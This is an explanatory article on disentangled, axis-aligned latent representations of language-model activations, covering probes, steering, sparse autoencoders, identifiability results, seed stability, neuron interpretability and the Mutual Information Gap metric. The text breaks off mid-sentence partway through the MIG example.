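# Disentangled, axis-aligned latent representations of neural network activations

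## What does it mean for one latent dimension to carry one concept?

A disentangled, axis-aligned latent representation describes a neural network's internal activity as a list of numbers, with a separate number for each concept of interest. Researchers obtain it by training a second network, an autoencoder, on the first network's activations, which are the values it computes as it runs. If this works as intended for a language model, one number rises when a text is toxic and stays the same when only the subject changes. Changing that number alone also changes how toxic the model's output is. The idea comes from interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

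### Activations and the directions in them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual stream at a given layer as the sum of the token's input embedding and the outputs of every block so far. An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one input or token. Many papers call this a "hidden state". In formulas, it is written as $h$ and has $d$ entries.

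The single entries of $h$ usually mean little. For the residual stream there is a simple reason, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give for word embeddings and extend to this case. Multiply every vector by some invertible matrix $M$, and build $M^{-1}$ into the weights that come next. The outputs stay exactly the same while every coordinate changes, so no coordinate can have been special to begin with. Neurons in the feed-forward blocks are different, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, and that gives concepts some reason to line up with them. Often they don't. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The term for such a neuron is polysemantic. (How bad the problem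 is has become less clear. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the latents of sparse autoencoders do. That is no help with the residual stream, which has no neurons in this sense.)

If concepts are not single entries, they may still be directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Its oldest support comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Written out, the hypothesis is that an activation is approximately a weighted sum,

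$$h \approx b + c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + \dots + c_m d_m,$$

where $c_i$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present, $d_i$ is that concept's write direction, and $b$ is a constant offset. The write direction is the vector by which the activation changes when only that concept changes. A concept's value can depend on the text in a very complicated way. Only the last step, from the values $c_i$ to the activation, has to be linear.

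*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as linear directions, from a weak form, that they represent some of them this way. The strong form has counterexamples, such as days of the week, whose representations lie on a circle. The weak form has a lot of support, but the evidence covers one concept at a time and can depend on how a person words the concept. In one case from the survey, linear classifiers on a model trained on Othello games distinguished white stones from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when they classified stones as "mine" or "yours". So a failure to find a direction for a concept can simply mean that someone defined the concept in the wrong way, which matters in a field where people choose the concepts in advance.

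A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Representing more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that when one concept is present, the measured value of a neighbouring concept also changes slightly.

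Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most $k$ of $m$ concepts are present at once, a number of dimensions $d$ of order $k^2 \log m$ is enough for a dot product to recover every concept's value to within a fixed error. With nonlinear decoding, order $k \log(m/k)$ is enough. For a fixed $k$, the number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But once $m$ exceeds $d$, the write directions can't all be at right angles.

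### Probes, mean differences and steering

Given some texts with a concept and some without, there are two standard ways to get a vector for it. The first is a probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from activations. The usual choice is logistic regression,

$$p(y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $y = 1$ means that the concept is present and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to predict the labels well. The weight vector $w$ is a read direction: its dot product with an activation gives an estimate of the concept. The second way is the difference in means, $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, the average activation of the texts with the concept minus the average of the texts without it.

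Either vector can do two jobs, which *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls measurement and intervention. Measurement takes the dot product of the vector with the activations. Intervention, or steering, adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs, to change its output. A weakness of both vectors is that they absorb whatever else accompanies the concept in the training texts. People also often find a vector using the standard for one job and then use it for the other. A two-dimensional example is enough to show how this goes wrong.

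### Two overlapping concepts

Take a network with two-dimensional activations and two concepts, with write directions

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8).$$

The directions $d_1 = (1,\ 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so they overlap. An activation is $h = c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 = (c_1 + 0.6\,c_2,\ 0.8\,c_2)$. For a text with $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 1$, this gives $h = (2.6,\ 0.8)$.

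How can one get $c_1$ back from $h$? The dot product with $d_1$ gives 2.6, which is too high, because 0.6 of it comes from the second concept. The right vectors come from putting the write directions into the columns of a matrix and inverting it:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $D^{-1}$ are the read directions, $r_1 = (1,\ -0.75)$ and $r_2 = (0,\ 1.25)$. They give $r_1 \cdot h = 2.6 - 0.6 = 2$ and $r_2 \cdot h = 1$, which are the correct values. This works because $r_1$ is perpendicular to $d_2$, and $r_2$ to $d_1$. The entry $-0.75$ in $r_1$ cancels the contribution of the second concept and doesn't describe how the network represents the first.

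Writing with a read direction also fails. Suppose someone wants to remove the first concept from this text. Subtracting $2 d_1$ leaves $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, where $c_1 = 0$ and $c_2$ is still 1. Subtracting $1.28 r_1$ instead leaves $(1.32,\ 1.76)$, where $c_1$ is also 0 but $c_2$ has risen from 1 to 2.2. Each concept's read and write directions would be the same vector only if the write directions were at right angles and had length 1.

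Garg and colleagues draw the same arrangement with the concepts "cat" and "happy", whose write directions overlap and whose read directions still recover both values exactly. They also prove that things can get much stranger in high dimensions. A concept's read and write directions can be almost at right angles to each other, while the write directions of different concepts nearly coincide, and dot products still recover every value to within a small error. (This takes long vectors. If all of them have length close to 1, the read and write directions have to agree closely.)

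*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a more abstract way to see that read and write directions are different kinds of object. If a matrix $A$ changes the coordinates of the activations, a write direction $d$ becomes $A d$, but a read direction $r$ has to become $A^{-\top} r$ to keep its dot products with the activations the same. Doubling the second coordinate in the example lengthens $d_2$ to $(0.6,\ 1.6)$ and shortens $r_2$ to $(0,\ 0.625)$.

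Real models behave much as the example suggests. Sadeghi and Becker took three instruction-tuned models and built a series of directions ranging from the plain mean difference to a probe that corrects for how activations vary among texts with the same label. The correction multiplies $\Delta\mu$ by an inverse covariance matrix. If the two concepts are independent and the second accounts for nearly all the variation among texts with the same $c_1$, this turns $d_1$ into a multiple of approximately $(1,\ -0.75)$, the same correction as in the example above. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

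The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 on held-out examples, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. AUROC is the chance that a random example with the concept scores above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The mean difference was better for steering, at least for truthfulness, where the direction near the probing optimum moved the models' answers only 21–64% as much. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered better than either, though most of that advantage shrank or vanished when the probing and steering texts matched. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was.

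### The autoencoder

Finding $D^{-1}$ was easy because the write directions were given. In a real network, we don't know these directions or even how many there are. An autoencoder is a way to learn both sets of vectors from activations. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a code $z$, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximate activation $\hat h$. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent. Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction.

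The classic autoencoder has fewer latents than inputs and so compresses. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have many more latents than inputs, but only a few of them are active at a time. The reasoning, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put it, is that a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while any one text contains few. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the two most common forms. The first is

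$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}},$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The last term, the L1 penalty, is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the latents, and it makes each active latent costly. A larger $\lambda$ means fewer active latents and a worse copy. A side effect is that the penalty pulls all latents toward zero, including those that ought to be large. The second form avoids this by fixing the number of active latents directly:

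$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 .$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder is unchanged. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the read direction of latent $i$, up to the bias and the nonlinearity, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its write direction. For the two concepts above, a linear autoencoder with encoder $D^{-1}$ and decoder $D$ reconstructs every activation perfectly, and its latents are exactly $c_1$ and $c_2$. Other encoder–decoder pairs reconstruct just as well with latents that mix the two concepts, so perfect reconstruction does not show that each latent matches one concept. In trained SAEs the rows and columns often differ. Garg and colleagues mention some confusion about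 which is the "true" direction of a concept, and they say a concept has both a read direction and a write direction.

A latent's position and scale are pure conventions. Swapping two latents, along with their encoder rows and decoder columns, doesn't change the copy. Neither does rescaling a latent. In the example, halving the first row to $(0.5,\ -0.375)$ and doubling the first column to $(2,\ 0)$ makes the latent hold $c_1/2$ but leaves the copy the same. A value of 3 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the same latent's values on other texts. Shrinking the latents and lengthening the decoder columns to match would lower an L1 penalty without changing the copy, so training usually holds the columns at length 1, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains. In a code without ReLU, the sign is also a convention. None of these choices affects which concept a latent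 carries, so a method that recovers the concepts up to order and scale has recovered them fully.

### Disentangled, axis-aligned and monosemantic

Papers use these three words loosely, and sometimes interchangeably. A code is disentangled if separate concepts are carried by separate parts of it. It is axis-aligned if, in addition, each concept has a single latent to itself. Monosemantic describes one latent, not a whole code: Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, apply it to a unit that consistently and exclusively encodes a single concept. Let $T$ be how toxic a text is and $F$ how formal it is, and consider some made-up codes for the pair:

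| Code | First latent monosemantic? | Disentangled? | Axis-aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(T,\ F)$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $(T,\ T,\ F)$ | yes | yes | no, toxicity takes up two latents |
| $(T,\ T+F)$ | yes | no | no |
| $(T+F,\ T-F)$ | no | no | no |

In the third row, the first latent is a perfect toxicity detector, but the second latent also contains toxicity. Setting the first to zero therefore does not remove toxicity from the code, and anyone who inspects only the first latent will miss this. The presence of a concept in latents other than its own is called leakage. Härle and colleagues' measure of monosemanticity also penalizes a latent if others carry its concept, so their use of the word is close to "axis-aligned" here.

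Sparsity is a fourth property, and it doesn't guarantee any of the others. In a small example from Bricken and colleagues, a network with a single on–off neuron has to predict the next token, and the correct token depends on which of four equally likely situations holds. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires in only one situation and about 0.7 if it fires in two. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition with only one neuron. The argument is about networks that predict tokens, whereas an SAE minimises squared error, but it shows that making units fire rarely is different from making each of them mean one thing.

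### What an aligned latent is good for

The first advantage of reserving a latent for a concept is knowing where to look for it. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for a specific feature among the things a good decomposition would allow. With an SAE, someone first has to find the right latent among thousands or millions, and it may not be there. Härle and colleagues point out that SAE training doesn't guarantee that a particular concept gets a latent. If training instead reserves a latent for toxicity from the start, one can read that latent on every token without having to search for it.

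The second is having one number to change. In the best-known demonstration, researchers at Anthropic found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in an ordinary SAE, and raising its value made the chatbot bring up the bridge in its answers. A steering vector can have the same kind of effect, but it doesn't show what else is in the activation. An aligned latent has a read direction and a write direction, and the other latents represent the rest of the activation. One can read the concept's current value, choose a new one, and add the difference times the decoder column to the activation. In the two-concept example, this turned $(2.6,\ 0.8)$ into $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and left the second concept at 1.

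In a real model, the effect of editing a latent depends on the later layers. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality and found that they worked reliably for only some behaviours. They worked better when the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction, and when the differences between paired examples pointed the same way. Editing an aligned latent also changes the activations along a single direction, so its reliability probably varies in the same way.

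## Why does learning to reconstruct activations not settle which axes are learned?

The reconstruction loss depends only on the activation and its reconstruction, so any change to the code that the decoder can undo leaves the loss unchanged. A linear autoencoder allows infinitely many such changes, and nearly all of them mix several concepts into each axis.

### The rotation argument

Let the columns of a matrix $A$ be the linearly independent write directions of $m$ concepts. Leaving out the constant offset, an activation with concept values $c$ is $h = Ac$. Because its columns are independent, $A$ has a left inverse $A^+$, meaning $A^+A = I$. (In the two-concept example, $A$ was $D$ and $A^+$ was $D^{-1}$.) The encoder $A^+$ gives the latents $z = A^+h = c$, one for each concept, and the decoder $A$ turns them back into $h$.

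Now take any invertible $m \times m$ matrix $L$, and use $L^{-1}A^+$ as the encoder and $AL$ as the decoder. The new copy is

$$\hat h = (AL)(L^{-1}A^+)\,h = A\,(LL^{-1})\,A^+h = AA^+h,$$

which is the same copy that the original autoencoder made. This holds for each activation separately, so the two autoencoders have equal loss on every dataset, however large. But the latents are now $L^{-1}c$ instead of $c$.

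With the earlier write directions $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, one can choose $L$ so that the latents are $c_1 + c_2$ and $c_1 - c_2$, neither of which measures either concept alone. The decoder columns become $(0.8,\ 0.4)$ and $(0.2,\ -0.4)$. The text with $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 1$ gets the code $(3,\ 1)$, which the decoder maps to $3\,(0.8,\ 0.4) + (0.2,\ -0.4) = (2.6,\ 0.8)$, the correct activation.

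Principal component analysis (PCA) removes this freedom by choosing its axes in order of variance. The first axis is the direction in which the activations vary most, and each later axis is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all earlier ones. A linear autoencoder with too few latents to copy everything learns the space spanned by the leading PCA axes, but its axes within that space are arbitrary. If the two concepts in the example are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the PCA axes are $(0.89,\ 0.45)$, with variance 1.6, and $(0.45,\ -0.89)$, with variance 0.4. These are the directions of $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 - d_2$, so the latents are again a sum and a difference of the concepts. PCA finds the individual concepts only if their write directions are at right angles and the concepts are uncorrelated with different variances.

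### Independent latents

One could add assumptions about the latents beyond requiring them to reconstruct the activations accurately. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) give a general way to work out how much each extra assumption narrows down the possible concepts. They treat concepts as random variables that generate the activations, and they look for every transformation of the concepts that is compatible with the assumptions. No amount of activation data can rule out a compatible transformation.

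If the only assumption is that concepts combine linearly, every invertible matrix passes, as above. If the concepts are also statistically independent with variance 1, only rotations and reflections pass. If the concepts are all Gaussian, the options can't be narrowed further, because a cloud of independent Gaussian values with equal variances is round and looks the same after any rotation or reflection. If at most one concept is Gaussian, the cloud isn't round, and only reorderings and changes of sign pass. Pierre Comon proved this in 1994, and it is the basis of linear independent component analysis (ICA). However, concepts in text are often far from independent. For example, toxic texts are probably more informal than average.

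Without linear mixing, independence is not enough at all. Researchers on images came up against this with the β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. A variational autoencoder encodes an image $x$ as a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over codes, and its loss includes a penalty for distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian with independent latents. The β-VAE gives this penalty a weight $\beta$ greater than 1:

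$$\mathcal{L} = \text{reconstruction loss} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Researchers hoped that penalizing this divergence would make each latent represent one independent factor, such as an object's position or size, and on simple images this often seemed to happen.

In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved that independence can't be the reason when it does. Take independent latents with any continuous distributions. Stretch each one separately so that it becomes a standard Gaussian, rotate them together, and then reverse the stretching. The new latents are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each depends on all of the old ones. A sufficiently flexible decoder can undo the whole procedure before it produces the image, so the images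 have exactly the same distribution too. The team also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that random seeds and hyperparameters mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. They concluded that disentanglement needs assumptions about both the model and the data, or some supervision. (Pairs of inputs that share most of their factors can be enough.)

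The 2019 theorem doesn't apply directly to SAEs because their linear decoders could not undo this stretching and rotating. SAEs also add the assumption, absent from the β-VAE, that only a few concepts are present at once.

### What sparsity adds

Take two concepts with write directions $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$. A concept that is present has the value 1 or −1, and latents may also be negative. A share $p$ of the inputs contain both concepts and the rest contain exactly one. Compare the true axes with axes turned by 45 degrees, where the latents are $(c_1 + c_2)/\sqrt 2$ and $(c_1 - c_2)/\sqrt 2$. Both codes copy every input perfectly, but they differ in the L1 penalty:

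| Input | L1 cost, true axes | L1 cost, axes turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| one concept | 1 | 0.707 + 0.707 = 1.414 |
| both concepts | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.414 + 0 = 1.414 |
| average | $1 + p$ | 1.414 |

The true axes have a lower average penalty than the merged ones when $p$ is below $\sqrt 2 - 1$, or about 0.41. Above that, merging the concepts gives the lower penalty. No intermediate angle is optimal, because the average penalty at an angle $\theta$ from 0 to 45 degrees is $(1+p)\cos\theta + (1-p)\sin\theta$, a concave function whose minimum is always at one of the two ends. The sparsity penalty therefore selects among axes that reconstruct the activations equally well, but it selects the true axes for concepts that rarely occur together and the wrong axes for concepts that usually do.

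The threshold depends on how we measure sparsity. If we count active latents, the true axes use $1 + p$ on average and the rotated ones use $2 - p$, so the threshold is 0.5. TopK can also favor the wrong axes when $k$ is too small. If the code may use only one latent per input, the true axes can't perfectly reconstruct an input that contains both concepts. With orthogonal decoder columns, squared error is then lowest when the axes are rotated by $\tfrac12 \arctan\frac{2p}{1-p}$. This angle is 6 degrees for $p = 0.1$ and 22.5 degrees for $p = 1/3$, and it is above zero whenever the concepts sometimes occur together.

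Most SAEs don't allow negative latents, which rules out the turned axes if concepts are either absent or present with the value 1. But an SAE also has spare latents. A third latent with decoder column $(0.707,\ 0.707)$ can reconstruct an input containing both concepts with a sparsity penalty of 1.414 instead of 2. This lowers the average penalty from $1 + p$ to $1 + 0.414p$ whenever $p$ is above zero. The SAE then uses one latent for a concept when it appears alone and a different latent when both concepts appear together.

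The ambiguity is worse when one concept implies another. Every text that names Paris names a city, so an SAE can replace its "Paris" latent with one for "city and Paris" and leave the "city" latent at zero on those texts. The code for each such text then needs one active latent instead of two, and the reconstruction is still perfect, but anyone who uses the "city" latent to find texts about cities will miss the ones that name Paris. This failure is called feature absorption. In a related failure, feature splitting, a small SAE's latent for a broad concept is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE.

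### When can an SAE recover the true concepts?

The classical theory of sparse dictionaries replaces the penalty with a hard limit of $s$ concepts per input. The version that Squires and Ravikumar prove also assumes that concepts combine linearly, that every set of $s$ concepts occurs together with freely varying values, and that every set of $2s$ or fewer write directions is linearly independent. Under these assumptions, only one dictionary fits the distribution of activations, up to reordering and rescaling.

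The theorem uses $2s$ because the difference between two codes with at most $s$ active latents has at most $2s$ active latents. If two different codes gave the same activation, the decoder would map their difference to zero, so the decoder columns for the latents active in that difference would be linearly dependent. In the toy network with five concepts arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, any three directions are linearly dependent but no two are, so the theorem covers this network only if one concept is present at a time.

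Real text is unlikely to contain every combination of $s$ concepts. Standard SAE training also doesn't enforce the condition on the write directions, so the usual SAE lacks the guarantee, as Squires and Ravikumar point out. Finally, the theorem is about dictionaries that fit perfectly given unlimited data, and it doesn't show whether training finds one.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a particular training algorithm recovers all the features when the data come from the paper's data model and some further conditions hold. In that model, each activation is a sparse sum of feature vectors with nonnegative coefficients, and there may be more features than dimensions. The algorithm adjusts each latent's bias throughout training so that the latent is active often enough to learn but not too often. In tests on language models with up to 1.5 billion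 parameters, a practical version learned more consistent features across runs than TopK did. This is useful evidence about the algorithm, but it can't confirm that the data model is right for language models, because nobody has a list of the true features to compare with.

One can check whether two training runs learn the same axes, and if they don't, at least one of them is wrong. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if independent runs give almost the same decoder columns and codes, up to order and sign.

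They first prove that stable decoder columns are not enough to determine which latents activate. For some dictionaries, a different encoder can reconstruct the activations equally well while activating different latents. The spare latent above is an example. With decoder columns $(1,\ 0)$, $(0,\ 1)$ and $(0.707,\ 0.707)$, the activation $(1,\ 1)$ can be encoded as either $(1,\ 1,\ 0)$ or $(0,\ 0,\ 1.414)$.

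They then give conditions that do suffice. Reconstruction error has to be low on almost all inputs. If one takes the latents active on one input together with those active on another, their decoder columns have to be nearly at right angles. Any two concepts also have to occur apart from each other sometimes, and their values have to vary. Two SAEs that satisfy all this must nearly agree, and the remaining difference goes to zero as the error does. (A concept that always comes with another, as "Paris" does with "city", breaks these conditions.)

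### Different seeds, different features

Nelson and colleagues trained several SAEs on the same activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, changing only the random seed. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, with 40 active per token. They matched the latents of two runs by the similarity of their decoder columns, then measured the overlap between the codes as the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

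| Variant | Reconstruction error | Cosine similarity of matched columns | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| TopK with signed latents | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| the same, plus a penalty on overlapping columns | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| the same, plus a multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs share about 23 of the 40 active latents on a typical token. Allowing negative latents raises this to about 31. The multi-step encoder has the lowest error in the table but also the lowest stability, so reconstructing activations more accurately did not make runs agree more. On synthetic data with 4,096 known directions drawn at random, the same variant was almost perfectly stable, with an overlap of 0.997. Nelson and colleagues attribute the gap to optimisation difficulties. Another possible explanation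 is that real activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (October 2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, look for the problem in the encoder instead. An SAE's encoder computes the whole code in one pass, and the result is often not the best sparse code for the current decoder, so the decoder learns from poor codes. Their method has no encoder and finds a sparse code for each activation by solving an optimisation problem. It then refits the active latents without the L1 penalty, which had made them too small, and updates the decoder. A further penalty keeps latents that are active together from having similar decoder columns.

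In synthetic tests with 768 dimensions, a TopK SAE's decoder columns had an average cosine similarity to the true directions of 0.98 with about 3,000 equally common concepts, but 0.23 with about 9,000. The new method recovered nearly all the concepts in all 16 settings, including those where some concepts were much rarer than others.

On two vision models and two language models, the average similarity of decoder columns across seeds was 0.84, and the correlation between matched latents was 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six kinds of SAE. Compared with the best SAE on each measure, which seems fairer, the gains were 1.9% and 13.3%. All four models are small, with 768-dimensional activations. Solving for each code separately is not enough on its own. On Pythia-160M, it left 9,767 of 12,288 latents permanently inactive and gave a similarity of 0.29. Adding the refitting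 step raised the similarity to 0.84 but left thousands of near-duplicate latents. The full method reached 0.81 with no duplicates.

Greater consistency also didn't stop features from splitting. In a dictionary with four times as many latents as dimensions, Choi and colleagues found a latent for golden retrievers. In a dictionary with sixteen times as many, six latents corresponded to it, responding to things like fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. The size of the dictionary therefore determines whether "golden retriever" has a latent to itself, even if one can see the split as finer detail.

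Disagreement across seeds is evidence against an SAE's latents, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the SAE has found the right concepts. In the synthetic tests, agreement correlated closely with recovery of the true concepts (0.90 for decoder columns and 0.99 for codes), but those concepts occurred independently of each other. In the two-concept example with $p$ above 0.41, every well-trained run would find the same turned axes, so the runs would agree perfectly even though the axes were wrong.

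### Why neurons are a special case

The rotation argument applies to the residual stream, whose coordinates are arbitrary, but it fails for neurons in the feed-forward blocks because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns $(1,\ -1)$ into $(1,\ 0)$. If one first rotates $(1,\ -1)$ by 45 degrees, the result is $(1.414,\ 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,\ -1)$ instead of $(1,\ 0)$, so the rotation changes what the layer computes. The only invertible matrices that give the same result whether applied before or after ReLU are reorderings and positive rescalings, the same changes that don't matter in an autoencoder.

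This makes the neuron axes special, but they could still carry mixtures of latent variables. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that each neuron encodes a single latent variable under some rather strict conditions. Nonnegative latent variables with exponential distributions must generate the data, and the network must learn to classify inputs. It needs exactly as many neurons as there are latent variables, and its activations can't be negative. Its solution must also have the smallest average squared activation among all equally accurate solutions with a fixed variance. The reason resembles the L1 calculation: for a given variance, a sum of two independent exponential values has a larger mean than one value alone, so a mixed neuron has a larger average squared activation.

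In the paper's experiments, networks with a linear output and networks with a ReLU output both recovered the latent variables almost perfectly up to a linear transformation. Each neuron came to represent a single variable only when the output was ReLU and the latent variables were sparse and nonnegative, and this took a long time. With fewer neurons than relevant variables, the guarantee no longer holds, and the best solution is generally not even linear. Language models presumably have more concepts than neurons in any one layer, so whether their neurons correspond to concepts is an empirical question.

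Researchers have usually held that most individual neurons don't have a single meaning, which was a large part of the reason for developing SAEs. Several studies from late 2026 dispute this. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata published by the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". It estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. On this account, much of what looks like a mixture is a neuron that has spread from one meaning to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". A famous neuron in an image model responds to both cats and cars, which Cammarata now attributes to a V shape that both have.

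The 90% comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on what counts as one thing and on the cutoff for weak activations. Some experts are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

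*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looks at what neurons write instead of what makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) explains that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. That vector is a write direction, like an SAE's decoder column. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. It looks polysemantic by its inputs, but in both cases it promotes the token "John", since the tool is John the Ripper. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions.

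Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how well short descriptions predict a neuron's behaviour. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its feed-forward "experts" for each token. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that the result depends on scale. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose about twentyfold. So individual neurons may be readable even though fully explaining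 one prediction still involves a great many of them.

These findings weaken the case for SAEs on feed-forward layers, as did the earlier result from Arora and colleagues that neurons are about as sparse as SAE latents. But they don't mean that any given concept has its own axis. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons are related to the fact. Someone who wants a single number for "the question asks for a birth city" may find that the model spreads it over dozens of neurons. The SAE theorems would not help much either, because they guarantee recovery of concepts only up to reordering. Even a perfect result would leave a person to find the right latent among thousands of unnamed ones.

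## How is the match between latents and concepts measured?

One way to measure the match is to check how well each latent predicts each concept in labeled texts. Another is to change a latent while the model runs and see what happens to the output. Checking predictions takes less work, and most scores do it that way, but a latent can predict a concept perfectly and still have no effect on the model.

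### The Mutual Information Gap

The Mutual Information Gap (MIG) comes from research on image autoencoders. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced it in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018) because an older score, from the β-VAE work, doesn't detect whether a code is axis-aligned. For example, a rotated toy code in *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) gets 0.96 on the older score and 0.17 on MIG.

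The entropy $H(y)$ of a label is the uncertainty about it in bits, and the mutual information $I(z; y)$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears once one knows the latent $z$. For each of $K$ concepts, MIG takes the latent with the most information about the concept, subtracts the information in the second-best latent, and divides by the entropy:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{j(k)};\, y_k) - \max_{j \neq j(k)} I(z_j;\, y_k)}{H(y_k)},$$

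where $j(k)$ is the best latent for concept $k$.

Suppose that every question asks about exactly one of six equally likely concepts, and that each concept has a perfect slot, which is 1 when the question asks about it and 0 otherwise. The label "asks for a birth city" is true of one question in six, so its entropy is

$$H = -\tfrac16 \log_2 \tfrac16 - \tfrac56 \log_2 \tfrac56 = 0.650 \text{ bits}.$$

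The birth-city slot removes all of this uncertainty. But the employer slot also carries some information about the label. If it is 1, the question isn't about a birth city. If it is 0, which happens five times out of six, the chance of a birth-city question is 1 in 5, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty. On average $\tfrac56 \times 0.722 = 0.602$ bits remain, so the employer slot carries 0.048 bits. The score is

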